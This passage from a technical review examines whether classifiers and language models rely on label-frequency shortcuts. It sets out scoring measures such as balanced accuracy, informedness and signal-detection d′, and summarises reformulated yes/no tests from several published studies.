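| Nothing else | 72.88 | 33.64 | 59.53 | 52.02 | 65.00 | 26.56 |
| MNLI | 78.24 | 42.66 | 65.47 | 52.02 | 65.00 | 43.75 |
| MNLI, contradiction or not | 79.49 | 43.25 | 68.01 | 54.94 | 70.00 | 20.31 |
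| SQuAD 2.0 | 62.13 | 35.27 | 53.81 | 44.15 | 65.00 | 23.44 |
| *Always "IDK"* | – | 33 | – | 52 | – | 33 |

Sulem and colleagues conclude that the task is considerably harder with three answers than with two. The last row of the table, which follows from the label shares, is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Without extra training, the model had almost the same accuracy as it would have had by answering "IDK" every time, both on BoolQ3L (33.64% against 33%) and on ACE-YNQA (52.02% against 52%). The model first trained on MNLI also got 52.02% on ACE-YNQA. Overall accuracy is not enough to tell whether the models answered "IDK" every time, but these scores are no evidence that they distinguished the three answers.

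The model trained only on BoolQ answered 72.88% of the answerable questions correctly. Those questions make up two-thirds of BoolQ3L, so the model would have scored about 48.6% on the whole development set without ever choosing IDK, more than any of the four models trained to use that option. Some of the IDK questions should have been easy, because the data contains so many off-topic paragraphs. It seems likely that something went wrong in training and that the fall from 72.88% to 33.64% overstates the difficulty of the task.

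BoolQ3L still had some use as training data. In another experiment, Sulem and colleagues trained BERT on it before SQuAD 2.0 and tested the model on questions that ask for a name, place or time. The F1 score on unanswerable questions rose from 28.46 to 70.73 when the text contained nothing of the right type, but only from 20.8 to 42.4 when it contained a tempting wrong answer. The gain was larger on the easier kind of question, as one would expect from a dataset with many unrelated paragraphs.

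### Unknown items and detection across datasets

In 2025, Ling and colleagues tested five language models (all since superseded) on 1,240 items from two datasets of logical deductions, FLD and FOLIO. They made "Unknown" the correct answer for half of the items and "True" or "False" for the other half. Always answering "Unknown" therefore scores 50%, compared with 33% if the three answers were equally common. With full instructions, the models scored between 45% and 52%.

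These similar totals came from very different answers. Llama-3.1-8B got 86% of the unknown items right but only 18% of the deducible ones, for a total of 51.9%. GPT-4o got 27% of the unknown items and 63% of the deducible ones right, for a total of 45.4%. Llama scored higher overall, but GPT-4o was right more than three times as often on the deducible items. In another condition, where the prompt suggested an answer, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo both scored exactly 50%. They got every unknown item right and every other item wrong, as if they had answered "Unknown" throughout.

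High accuracy at spotting unanswerable questions may also depend on how a dataset was built. Lavi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two language models to detect unanswerable questions in each of four datasets. It caught about 87% of them when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On the other datasets, the figure fell by an average of 30.2%. This drop suggests that much of what the classifier learned was specific to one dataset, possibly cues left by the way it was built.

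A simpler method in the same study subtracts the model's average activations on answerable questions from those on unanswerable ones and uses the difference to score questions. This method caught slightly fewer unanswerable questions at first (82% to 84%), but its performance fell by only 7.4% on other datasets. The models therefore seem to represent something about missing information that the four datasets have in common, although the best cut-off score still varied from one dataset to another.

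A further experiment separated a model's readiness to abstain from its ability to tell when it should. When Lavi and colleagues added a large multiple of this difference to the models' activations, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones.

### Two systems with the same score

A test might have 300 questions whose answer is "yes", 300 whose answer is "no", and 300 that are unanswerable because they are paired with passages on other subjects. One system reads every passage correctly but answers "no" whenever it finds no support for "yes". Another can only detect whether the passage and question share a topic. It answers "unanswerable" when they don't, and otherwise picks "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability.

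| System | "Yes" questions right | "No" questions right | Unanswerable questions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly, but answers "no" without support | 300 | 300 | 0 | 600 (66.7%) |
| Recognises the topic and guesses the rest | 150 (expected) | 150 (expected) | 300 | 600 (66.7%, expected) |

Both scores are twice the 33.3% that a system would get by always giving the same answer. On the 600 answerable questions alone, the first system would have scored 100% and the second about 50%. Adding the unanswerable questions and reporting only the total would therefore hide a difference that the two-answer test clearly shows.

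The results for each answer show how the two systems differ, and the wrong answers help explain why. All 300 of the first system's errors are "no" answers to unanswerable questions. It may be following the timetable convention, in which case clearer instructions might fix the problem. The second system's errors are all on answerable questions, and changing the instructions won't give it the reading ability it lacks.

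Unanswerable questions can also help test for reliance on label frequencies if they are split by the label they ask about. Suppose "before" is a common label and "after" a rare one, and a system answers "yes" to 60% of the unanswerable questions about "before" but only 10% of those about "after". A general preference for "yes" should raise both figures, so it does not explain the gap. The system may be assuming the more common label when information is missing, although general knowledge of how such events usually unfold could have the same effect.

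## How should the results be scored?

How good an accuracy of 60% is depends on how many questions a system can get right without reading the input. The first figure to calculate is therefore the score of a content-blind rule, which answers without reading the input. On a yes/no test with within-label balance, every rule that looks only at the asked label scores 50%. If "yes", "no" and "unanswerable" are equally common for each asked label, such a rule scores 33.3%. Without that balance, it can score much higher, like the rule that scored 77.5% on the 2,000 questions about A, B and C.

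### Scores for pairs of questions

Some tests give credit only when a system gets two related questions right. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models two questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Random guessing gets both right 25% of the time. A system that always answers "yes" gets 50% of the questions right but 0% of the pairs. An early model, mPLUG-Owl, got exactly these scores on the counting questions, so it must have given the same answer to both questions about every picture. BLIP-2 got 56.7% of the position questions right but only 16.7% of the pairs. These figures imply that it gave the same answer to both questions for 24 of the 30 pictures, which the accuracy alone does not show.

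Coin flips get both questions right in 25% of pairs, but other rules that ignore the input can do better. Suppose each pair asks about an item's true label and one wrong label, and three labels are used equally often in both roles. The rule "yes to A, no to B and C" then gets both questions right whenever the true label is A, which is a third of the pairs. With two labels, it gets half of them. Pairing two inputs with the same label is safer, because a rule that sees only the label must give the same answer twice and so scores 0%. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind. One of the tools it asks about is a humidifier, which is a wise choice for a very dry room but not for a dangerously wet one.

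Pairs can also consist of two wordings with the same correct answer. The share of pairs whose answers would match by chance then depends on how often the system answers "yes". Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculate it as q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of "yes" answers. With one of their wordings, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of a balanced set of questions. A system with that rate in both wordings would give matching answers to 66% of pairs even if its answers were otherwise random.

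These calculations assume that nothing else in a question gives its answer away, which a test-maker can check. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a control that pairs each question with another question's answer options. A model that reads the question should then score at chance. For yes/no questions, the equivalent is to attach each question to a randomly chosen input and keep the original answer key. If the system still scores well above 50%, the wording of the questions must be helping it.

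### Balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and informedness

Most of the common measures for yes/no tests can be defined from two rates. The hit rate (H) is the share of "yes" answers among questions whose correct answer is "yes", and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of "yes" answers among questions whose correct answer is "no". Both terms are from signal detection theory.

Balanced accuracy is a system's accuracy calculated separately for each correct answer and then averaged. In a yes/no test, it equals (H + 1 − F)/2, where H is the rate of "yes" answers when yes is correct and F is the rate when no is correct. This is the same as ordinary accuracy if the correct answers are balanced. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that the chance level of balanced accuracy with n possible answers is always 1/n, however common each answer is. Because it is an average,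 a system that gets 65% of both kinds of question right scores the same as one that gets 90% of one kind and 40% of the other.

Informedness, also known as Youden's J, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F). In a yes/no test, it is balanced accuracy rescaled so that coin flips or a constant answer score 0 and a perfect system scores 1. Vickers, Barrault and colleagues recommend it in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2023) because it gives no credit for guessing. They simulated a system that knows half the answers and guesses the rest. On questions with two possible answers, its accuracy was 75%, but its informedness was 0.5, the share of answers it knew.

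Macro-F1 is harder to interpret. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". On a balanced yes/no test, flipping a coin gives a macro-F1 of 0.50 and always answering "yes" gives 0.33. If 90% of the answers are "no", flipping a coin gives about 0.40 and always answering "no" gives 0.47, so a score of 0.45 is better than the first kind of guessing but worse than the second. Opitz also found a second formula in use under the same name, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5, so anyone who reports macro-F1 should state which one they used.

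If all the questions are pooled, informedness does not make rebalancing the dataset unnecessary here, contrary to what Vickers and colleagues argue. In the 2,000-question example, the rule "yes if asked about A, otherwise no" answers "yes" to 700 of the 1,000 questions whose answer is "yes" and to 150 of the other 1,000. Its informedness is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, although it ignores the items. When H and F are calculated separately for each asked label, the rule has H = F = 1 for A and H = F = 0 for B and C, so its informedness is 0 for every label. Averaging the three values removes the asked label's advantage without discarding any questions. The average still depends on the smallest groups, such as the 100 "yes" questions about C, and other cues in the wording remain.

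A measure that ignores base rates can't show how useful a system's answers will be in practice. Le Folgoc and colleagues pair informedness with markedness, which is the precision of the "yes" answers plus the precision of the "no" answers, minus 1. Their lung-nodule network has an informedness of about 0.50 at any base rate, but its markedness in the screening programme would be only about 0.03.

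### Separating discrimination from a lean towards "yes"

Two systems can have the same accuracy but make opposite errors. Dong and colleagues compared two small open models on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool at the right times. The models' balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

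Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate from the tendency to say "yes". It assumes that each question produces some amount of internal evidence for "yes", and that the system answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the standard version, the evidence has a normal distribution both for questions whose answer is "yes" and for those whose answer is "no", with the same spread but different means. The two measures are

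d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. The distance between the means, in units of their spread, is d′. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them is c, which is negative for a system that leans towards "yes" and positive for one that leans towards "no".

If H = 0.90 and F = 0.60, then z(H) is about 1.28 and z(F) about 0.25, so d′ is about 1.03 and c about −0.77. The system can discriminate to some extent, but it leans strongly towards "yes". The table compares it with two other systems on a balanced test.

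| System | H | F | Accuracy | Informedness | Macro-F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "yes" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| No lean | 0.65 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Leans towards "no" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1.03 | +0.77 |

Accuracy and informedness are the same for all three systems. Macro-F1 is slightly lower for the two that favor one answer, but it doesn't show which answer they favor. According to d′, those two discriminate better than the third, which favors neither. With the threshold at the midpoint, a system with a d′ of 1.03 would be right about 70% of the time, so favoring one answer lowers its accuracy by about five percentage points.

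You can also expose a lean by reporting the worse of the two accuracies. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, call this the "competence floor", and only 9 of the 29 language models they tested beat chance on it. The floor is low for every system that nearly always gives the same answer. But it again combines the lean and the discrimination in one number. The first system in the table has a floor of 40%, below the 50% expected from coin flips, even though it can partly tell the two kinds of question apart.

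The formulas fail if H or F is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *Phonological discrimination and contrast detection in pupillometry*, a study of human listeners, uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of questions of each kind. With this correction, a perfect hit rate gives a z of about 2.7 on 150 questions and about 1.9 on 15, so large values of d′ partly reflect the number of questions.

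The equal spreads are also an assumption. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative for unequal ones,

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (s·z(H) − z(F))

where s is the spread for "no" questions divided by the spread for "yes" questions. If s were 0.8, the system that leans towards "yes" would have a dₐ of 0.85 and the one that leans towards "no" would have 1.19, although their d′ is the same. A single pair of H and F cannot reveal s. Estimating it requires graded answers, such as the probability that a model gives to "yes".

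One can also test whether the theory fits a model by changing something that should affect only the model's threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026), which had language models judge whether texts were written by AI, told the models that AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts. This should change c but not d′. The value of c on its own is less informative because, as Dong and colleagues point out, it depends on each benchmark's mix of examples and cannot be compared across benchmarks.

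### Estimating the reliance on label frequency

A label-frequency shortcut should appear as a stronger lean towards "yes" for common labels than for rare ones. A logistic regression can estimate this directly:

logit P(yes) = a + b·truth + g·log(training frequency of the asked label)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. "Truth" is 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", so b measures how much the correct answer affects the system's answers. The coefficient g measures how much the label's frequency affects them for questions with the same correct answer. Frequency makes no difference if g is 0, while a g of 1 means that doubling a label's frequency doubles the odds of a "yes".

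This regression is an illustration, not an established part of such tests, but similar methods exist. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) used logistic regressions to test whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counted more successfully when the text or the answer was more probable. In economics, *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) gives separate weights to the prior log odds and to the evidence. It estimated a weight of 0.68 on the prior, where a weight below 1 means that people neglect base rates and a weight above 1 means that they overuse them. Estimating these weights requires knowing how strong the evidence was in each case, whereas the regression above is given only the correct answer.

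As an invented example, let the training frequencies be 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C, and let a = 0.76, b = 1.79 and g = 1.

| Asked label | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (70%) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| B (20%) | 0.72 | 0.30 | 71% | 1.11 | −0.03 |
| C (10%) | 0.56 | 0.18 | 69% | 1.09 | +0.39 |

The system discriminates about equally well for all three labels, but its threshold rises as the label becomes rarer. Its accuracy is 68% when each label has the same number of questions. The same system with g = 0 and no lean would score 71%. Strong reliance on frequency can therefore lower accuracy on a balanced test by less than three points, so a good score does not rule it out.

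A positive g also needs careful interpretation, because with three labels it rests on only three frequencies, and labels differ in other ways. For example, "before" may be both more common in the training data than "includes" and more familiar as an English word. A classifier may also recognise common labels better because it has seen more examples of them. That would raise H and lower F for those labels, whereas the shortcut raises both. Adding the product of truth and log frequency to the regression accounts for this difference. The most convincing check is to train the same classifier twice, swapping the frequencies of two labels, and see whether the lean changes with them. For a prompted language model, the relevant training frequency is usually unknown.

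### How many questions are enough?

If the questions are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and 1.96 standard errors on each side give a 95% interval. For 900 questions and an accuracy of 50%, this is ±3.3 percentage points, so a score of 52% is compatible with guessing. Smaller groups have wider intervals, such as ±6.9 points for the 200 questions about C. The interval for informedness is twice as wide as the one for balanced accuracy because informedness has a scale twice as long.

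Questions about the same input are usually not independent. If a system misunderstands a news report, it may get every question about it wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that accounts for this and applies it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large as under the simple formula, which assumes independence, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The correction can also make the standard error smaller. If each item has one "yes" and one "no" question, a system that always answers "yes" scores 50% in every sample, so its standard error should be zero.

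The simplest general solution is to resample whole inputs:

1. Draw as many inputs as the test has, at random and with replacement, and take all the questions about each one.
2. Recalculate every measure, including d′ and g, using H and F for each asked label because the new sample will not be perfectly balanced.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

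If several items come from one news report, resampling should draw whole reports. It also needs enough inputs to draw from, and 900 questions about 30 reports count as only 30 inputs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, including tests with grouped questions, and recommends Bayesian methods for them.

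### Comparing the original and reformulated scores

The two accuracies have different chance levels, so accuracy can fall from the original test to the yes/no test without any loss of ability. Suppose a classifier labels half the items correctly from their content and chooses A for the rest, and that A is the correct label for 70% of the items in each half. Its original accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. On yes/no questions with within-label balance, its answers for the second half are right 50% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Accuracy falls by ten points, but in both tests it is halfway between the content-blind score (70% in the original test, 50% in the yes/no test) and 100%.

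The yes/no format can also lower the score by itself. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's accuracy was 0.854 when it chose directly between the options. On the same sets of options, its accuracy was at most 0.785 when it answered a separate yes/no question about each option and the one with the highest probability of "yes" counted as its choice.

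In the table below, "high" on the original test means that the accuracy looks good by itself, even if the majority baseline is nearly as high. On the reformulated test, "high" means that the accuracy's 95% interval lies well above 50%, and "at chance" means that the interval includes 50%.

| Original score | Reformulated score | Explanations that remain open | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
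| High | High | The classifier uses evidence in the input; it uses other cues that survived the balancing; it relies on label frequency only in part; it has seen the items before | g, and the scores with missing or shuffled inputs |
| High | At chance | The classifier relied on label frequency; it leans so far towards one answer that its discrimination hardly shows; it cannot handle the new format; retraining used too few examples; the conversion produced wrong answers | H and F for each label, and a sample of the questions read by people |
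| Low | High | The original labels were hard to tell apart, but the wrong labels in the new questions are easy to reject; the original format was the problem; the classifier had learned base rates that do not fit the test data | Which labels it confused in the original task |
| Low | At chance | The classifier cannot do the task; the annotations are unreliable; it leans strongly towards one answer in both formats; the test is too small to detect a modest ability | Agreement between annotators, d′, and the width of the interval |

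## What have reformulated tests found?

Most researchers who have changed a question format or balanced the answers did so to raise accuracy or to test for a shortcut other than label frequency. In their results, the clearest signs that a classifier relies on label frequencies are wrong answers that favour common labels, and a drop in accuracy when the only change is how often each answer is correct.

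### Questions about pictures

The most direct evidence comes from VQA, a large dataset of questions about pictures. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, point out that answering "yes" to every VQA question that begins "Do you see a" is correct 87% of the time. They therefore paired each question with a second, similar picture for which the answer was different. All the models they tested did worse on the balanced dataset. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Yin and Yang*, had already done this for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, pairing each question with one scene where the answer was "yes" and one where it was "no".

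Pairing is stricter than balancing answers within each label, because each whole question, not just the label it asks about, occurs equally often with each answer. The lower scores on VQA therefore suggest that the models had learned the usual answers to certain kinds of question. However, the two pictures in a pair are chosen to be similar, so some of the drop may come from the need to notice smaller details.

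POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, provides evidence about individual labels. Models were especially prone to report absent objects that were common in their training instructions or that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. A label-frequency shortcut would produce the first tendency, but the second is a different shortcut because it depends on what the picture shows. The exact scores are less reliable, because *RePOPE* found that annotation errors were unevenly distributed across POPE's subsets and that correcting them changed the models' ranking.

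### The order of events

Yuan, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT*, compared question formats on three collections of news reports in which pairs of events have labels like "before" and "after". Their direct prompt listed the labels and asked which one applied. Their staged prompt first asked whether the two event words referred to the same event, then went through the labels one at a time with yes/no questions.

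The staged prompt raised ChatGPT's F1 score from 25.3 to 52.4 on MATRES, from 17.8 to 37.0 on TB-Dense, and from 15.3 to 24.3 on TDDMan, where the events are often far apart in the text. The best trained models in the comparison scored 88.2, 84.9 and 56.3.

The format also changed which answers ChatGPT favoured. The table gives each label's recall divided by its precision on TDDMan. This ratio is the number of times a model chose the label for every pair that has it, so a value of 2 means the model chose it twice as often as it should have.

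| Label | Recall, direct prompt | Times chosen per true case | Recall, staged prompt | Times chosen per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 22.9% | 0.8 | 70.8% | 2.0 |
| After | 9.0% | 0.6 | 4.3% | 0.1 |
| Includes | 17.7% | 0.4 | 11.2% | 0.3 |
| Is included | 0.7% | 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.1 |
| Simultaneous | 39.1% | 10.0 | 0.0% | – |

With the direct prompt, ChatGPT chose "simultaneous", a rare label, ten times too often, which is the opposite of what a label-frequency shortcut would produce. With the staged prompt, it chose "before" twice as often as it should have and almost never chose "after". A preference for a common label could explain this, but so could the order of the questions or a tendency to place events in the order the text mentions them.

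On MATRES, ChatGPT with the staged prompt found 71.6% of the "before" pairs and 41.8% of the "after" pairs, but only 8.1% of the "vague" pairs and 2.9% of the "equal" ones. Deep, a trained model from 2019, got none of the "vague" or "equal" pairs right. Yuan and colleagues therefore consider ChatGPT slightly better on rare labels. Relying on label frequencies could explain Deep's zeros, but so could having too few training examples of those labels.

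In *Will LLMs Replace the Encoder-Only Models in Temporal Relation Classification?*, Roccabruna, Rizzoli and Riccardi (2024) compared seven language models with RoBERTa, a smaller model that they trained on the task. They gave the language models one worked example per label and tried three formats: naming the label, answering a separate yes/no question about each label, and answering the same questions in sequence with the earlier answers visible. The table shows micro-F1 scores, which pool all decisions, for the strongest of the seven and for RoBERTa.

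| Dataset | Llama 2 70B, naming the label | Llama 2 70B, separate questions | Llama 2 70B, questions in sequence | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATRES | 36.6 | 37.0 | 65.3 | 87.6 |
| TIMELINE | 39.4 | 48.0 | 62.5 | 87.9 |
| TB-Dense | 27.1 | 9.3 | 31.4 | 83.1 |

These scores should be compared with the score of a model that always answers "before", the majority label. Roccabruna and colleagues removed the "vague" pairs from MATRES, so that model's score would equal the percentage of the remaining pairs that are "before". This must be at least 53%, given that the ChatGPT study reported recall of 57.7% overall and 41.8% or less on every label except "before". None of the seven models reached 53 with separate questions, and only GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B exceeded it by more than five points with questions in sequence.

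Asking the questions in sequence can also raise a model's score without improving how well it reads the text. When the questions were asked separately, the models answered "yes" to more than one label for 12% of the pairs on average, and these contradictions counted as errors. The contradictions disappeared when the models' earlier answers were included in the input. But a model can also avoid contradictions by answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the rest, regardless of the text. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, avoids this problem. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* found that adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to a request changed Jev's average probability for an option by less than 0.0006.

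Training on the yes/no format had mixed effects. On MATRES, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B scored 76.5 when it named the label and 84.3 when it answered the questions in sequence. On TIMELINE, which uses the same labels, the yes/no format lowered its score from 61.3 to 41.5.

In *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency*, Kougia, Sedova and colleagues (2024) used 310 hospital discharge summaries. Their five questions spelled out each label, for example by asking whether one event started before the other started and ended before the other ended. The annotations distinguish only "before", "after" and "overlap", so the researchers mapped the answers onto those three labels. As a result, a system that always answers "yes" predicts all three labels for every pair. Its recall is 100% and its precision is a third, so its F1 score is 0.50.

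Only three of the nine combinations of model and prompt beat that score on the annotated pairs. The best, Llama 2 70B with one question at a time, scored 0.615, while the best of the trained systems scored 0.820. Gemma 7B scored 0.564 when it received all five questions together, but it gave more than one label to as many as 97% of the pairs. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 gave too few labels and found only 8.3% of the correct ones. Kougia and colleagues used an optimisation method to remove the contradictions, but the F1 scores did not improve. The errors therefore went beyond inconsistency, but without results for each label, it is unclear whether the models favoured common ones.

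*Looking for the Bottleneck in Fine-grained Temporal Relation Classification* (Sousa, Campos and Jorge, 2026) splits each label into four comparisons between the start and end points of the two events. A small trained model classifies each comparison as earlier, equal or later, and the system then chooses the label that best fits the results. It scored 70.1% on TempEval-3 on a measure that takes implied relations into account, the best result so far on that dataset.

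The aim was accuracy, and the split does not remove the label frequencies, since every "before" pair becomes four comparisons with the answer "earlier". However, the system also scores every pair in both directions, which would be useful in a test. It multiplies the matching probabilities, such as those for "A is earlier than B" and "B is later than A". If the model inflates the probability of "earlier" by a constant factor, the combined scores for both orders rise equally and the bias cancels out.

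### Relations, rules and long options

*Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data* (Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) reports a different shortcut in classifiers trained on TACRED, a dataset in which annotators labelled the relation between two marked expressions in a sentence, such as a person and a date of birth. Given "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", a classifier may check only that the sentence mentions a birth and that the marked expressions are a person and a year. It will correctly say that Ed was born in 1561, but it will say the same of John when "John" and "1561" are marked.

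TACRED rarely exposes this error, because annotators labelled more than one pair in only 17.2% of its sentences. To build a harder test, the researchers ran a classifier based on the language model SpanBERT over Wikipedia, picked sentences in which it had assigned the same relation to two different pairs, and labelled the pairs by hand. The resulting test, CRE, has 10,844 yes/no decisions about 30 relations. Judging from the published accuracies, "yes" is correct for about 44% of the decisions.

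The researchers also tested question-answering models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which can abstain when a text doesn't contain the answer. To check whether Mark founded FB, they asked "Who founded FB?" and a second question about what Mark had founded. A correct answer to either question counted as a "yes". The table compares these models with the classifiers.

| Model | Correct when the relation holds | Correct when it does not | Balanced accuracy |
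|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, relation classifier | 89.7% | 42.5% | 66.1% |
| BERT, relation classifier | 70.0% | 64.8% | 67.4% |
| KnowBERT, relation classifier | 84.2% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa, relation classifier | 82.9% | 65.3% | 74.1% |
| SpanBERT, question answering | 71.5% | 78.7% | 75.1% |
| BERT, question answering | 62.9% | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| ALBERT, question answering | 71.5% | 78.8% | 75.2% |

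On TACRED itself, the question-answering models had F1 scores of 52.0 to 61.4, well below the classifiers' 67.5 to 71.5. Rosenman and colleagues conclude that the question-answering models are better at linking an event to its participants, but the table supports this only in part. With question answering, BERT answered "no" more often and its balanced accuracy did not improve. SpanBERT's balanced accuracy rose nine points, but the researchers chose the test sentences because the SpanBERT classifier's answers looked suspicious. The best question-answering model scored only about one point higher than the RoBERTa classifier.

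The errors show that the classifiers used a shortcut other than preferring the most common label. TACRED's most common label is "no relation", but the classifiers predicted "yes" too often. They may have relied on a narrower frequency pattern. When a TACRED sentence mentions a birth and the marked expressions are a person and a year, the person is usually the one who was born. Balancing "yes" and "no" for each relation would not remove this pattern. CRE weakens it by including the other people in the same sentence.

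Adding half of CRE to the training data raised the SpanBERT classifier's accuracy on the other half from 41.6% to 83.4% for cases where the relation does not hold, and lowered it from 89.5% to 85.7% for cases where it does. Its score on the standard test, TACRED, barely reflected these changes, rising from 70.8 to 71.0.

ShARC, a dataset of conversations about rules, had other patterns that a model could exploit. Given the text of a rule and a user's question, such as whether they can continue paying UK National Insurance, the system must answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", or ask a follow-up question. Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Conversational QA*, found that the final answer matched the user's last reply in 74.6% of training cases with a "yes" or "no" answer.

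They wrote a simple program to exploit such patterns:

1. If there is no background information, no follow-up question so far and little overlap in words between the question and the rule, it answers "irrelevant".
2. Otherwise, if the rule has more clauses than the conversation has follow-up questions, it turns the next clause into a question.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the user's last reply.

The program chose the right kind of response 63.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% to 68.6% for three neural models. The researchers then shuffled the earlier questions and replies in about 20% of the test conversations. If a rule requires several conditions, the order in which the user confirms them does not affect the answer. Yet accuracy fell by 4.1 to 5.2 points for the neural models and by 5.3 points for the program. Some of the shuffled conversations were unnatural, which may explain part of the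 drop, but the models probably relied on the last reply too.

Verma and colleagues also made a modified dataset with fewer of these patterns. After training on the modified data, BERT-QA, one of the neural models, scored about 66% on the original, shuffled and modified test conversations. It beat the program by 9.5 points on the modified conversations, up from 4.9 points in the original comparison. But another model, BiSon, scored about the same as the program on those conversations (56.6% against 56.5%).

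One of ShARC's patterns does involve label frequency. When a training conversation has no background information and no earlier questions, the answer is "irrelevant" two-thirds of the time. A classifier could use this empty history to predict the label, just as it could use the hospital to predict pneumonia in the X-ray example.

Yes/no questions can also remove a shortcut unrelated to label frequency, the preference for longer options. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. When the correct option was shorter than the wrong ones, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it only 26.6% of the time. When the model instead judged each option with a separate yes/no question, and its most confident "yes" counted as its choice, accuracy rose to 69.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached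 when the correct option was longer. But the model could no longer compare similar options directly, and its accuracy on short options of equal length fell from 61.0% to 51.3%.

### Typed decision models

Jev is a typed decision model, a new class of system. The user provides an input, a question and a set of options, each with a short name and a definition, and the model returns a probability for each option. In October 2026, Azizi and colleagues reported that the names override the definitions in several open models of this kind.

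One test used 833 items from three text-classification tasks and varied the names and definitions of the answer options. The main example, one of the three versions of an open model called LAYA, was right 84.9% of the time with both names and definitions, and 85.6% with the definitions deleted. With the definitions kept but the names replaced by A, B and so on, it was right 79.7% of the time. When each name was attached to another option's definition, accuracy fell to 13.6%, because the model followed the names rather than the definitions.

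Label frequencies cannot explain that result. The most common label in each task makes up only 50% to 53% of the items, so a model that always chose it would have been right about half the time. The result occurred because LAYA's software puts the names into the model's input. When the researchers removed them, without retraining the model, the names made no difference. VON, another open model, receives only the definitions and was right 85.1% of the time whatever the names were. When the researchers added the names to its input, its accuracy with the mismatched names fell to 22.8%.

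Reformulated tests use "yes" and "no" as option names. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) found that these names changed 32.5% of Jev's decisions on 1,200 questions, compared with about 2% for the names 0 and 1. Balanced accuracy fell from 71.3% to 51.6%, close to chance. A classifier could therefore fail a yes/no test because of those words even if it ignores label frequencies.

Negated questions exposed a separate problem, which is that models largely ignored the negation. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions from seven tasks, LAYA's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8%, and VON's from 73.8% to 26.3%. Each pair of figures adds up to about 100%, which means that the models gave nearly the same answers even though the correct answers had reversed. On a test that asks every question in both forms, such a model would score about 50% despite using the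 input.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared Jev with published methods on 46 test sets. Without any training examples, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of them. On MATRES, Jev scored 72.3, compared with 56.7 for a prompted language model and 83.2 for the trained system. The trained system may have outscored Jev because it had learned the label frequencies, but it had also learned how the annotators used the labels, which could explain the gap too.

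The second explanation seems to matter. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of Jev's 34 lower scores mainly to annotation rules that the label's name does not convey, such as the use of "vague" in TB-Dense. A language model drafted these attributions and one of the researchers checked them, so the count is uncertain. The researchers also tested the idea directly by adding such rules to the questions. This raised the scores by 2.5 points even after a correction for class frequencies, so missing frequency information was not the whole problem.

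Newer models still need to be compared with a majority baseline. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a task with five levels of helpfulness, in which always choosing the most common level was correct 42% of the time. Jev and similar models scored between 31% and 49%, and a language model that reasoned before answering scored 33%. The researchers set the task aside because no model clearly beat the baseline.

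### Which parts of the method have researchers used?

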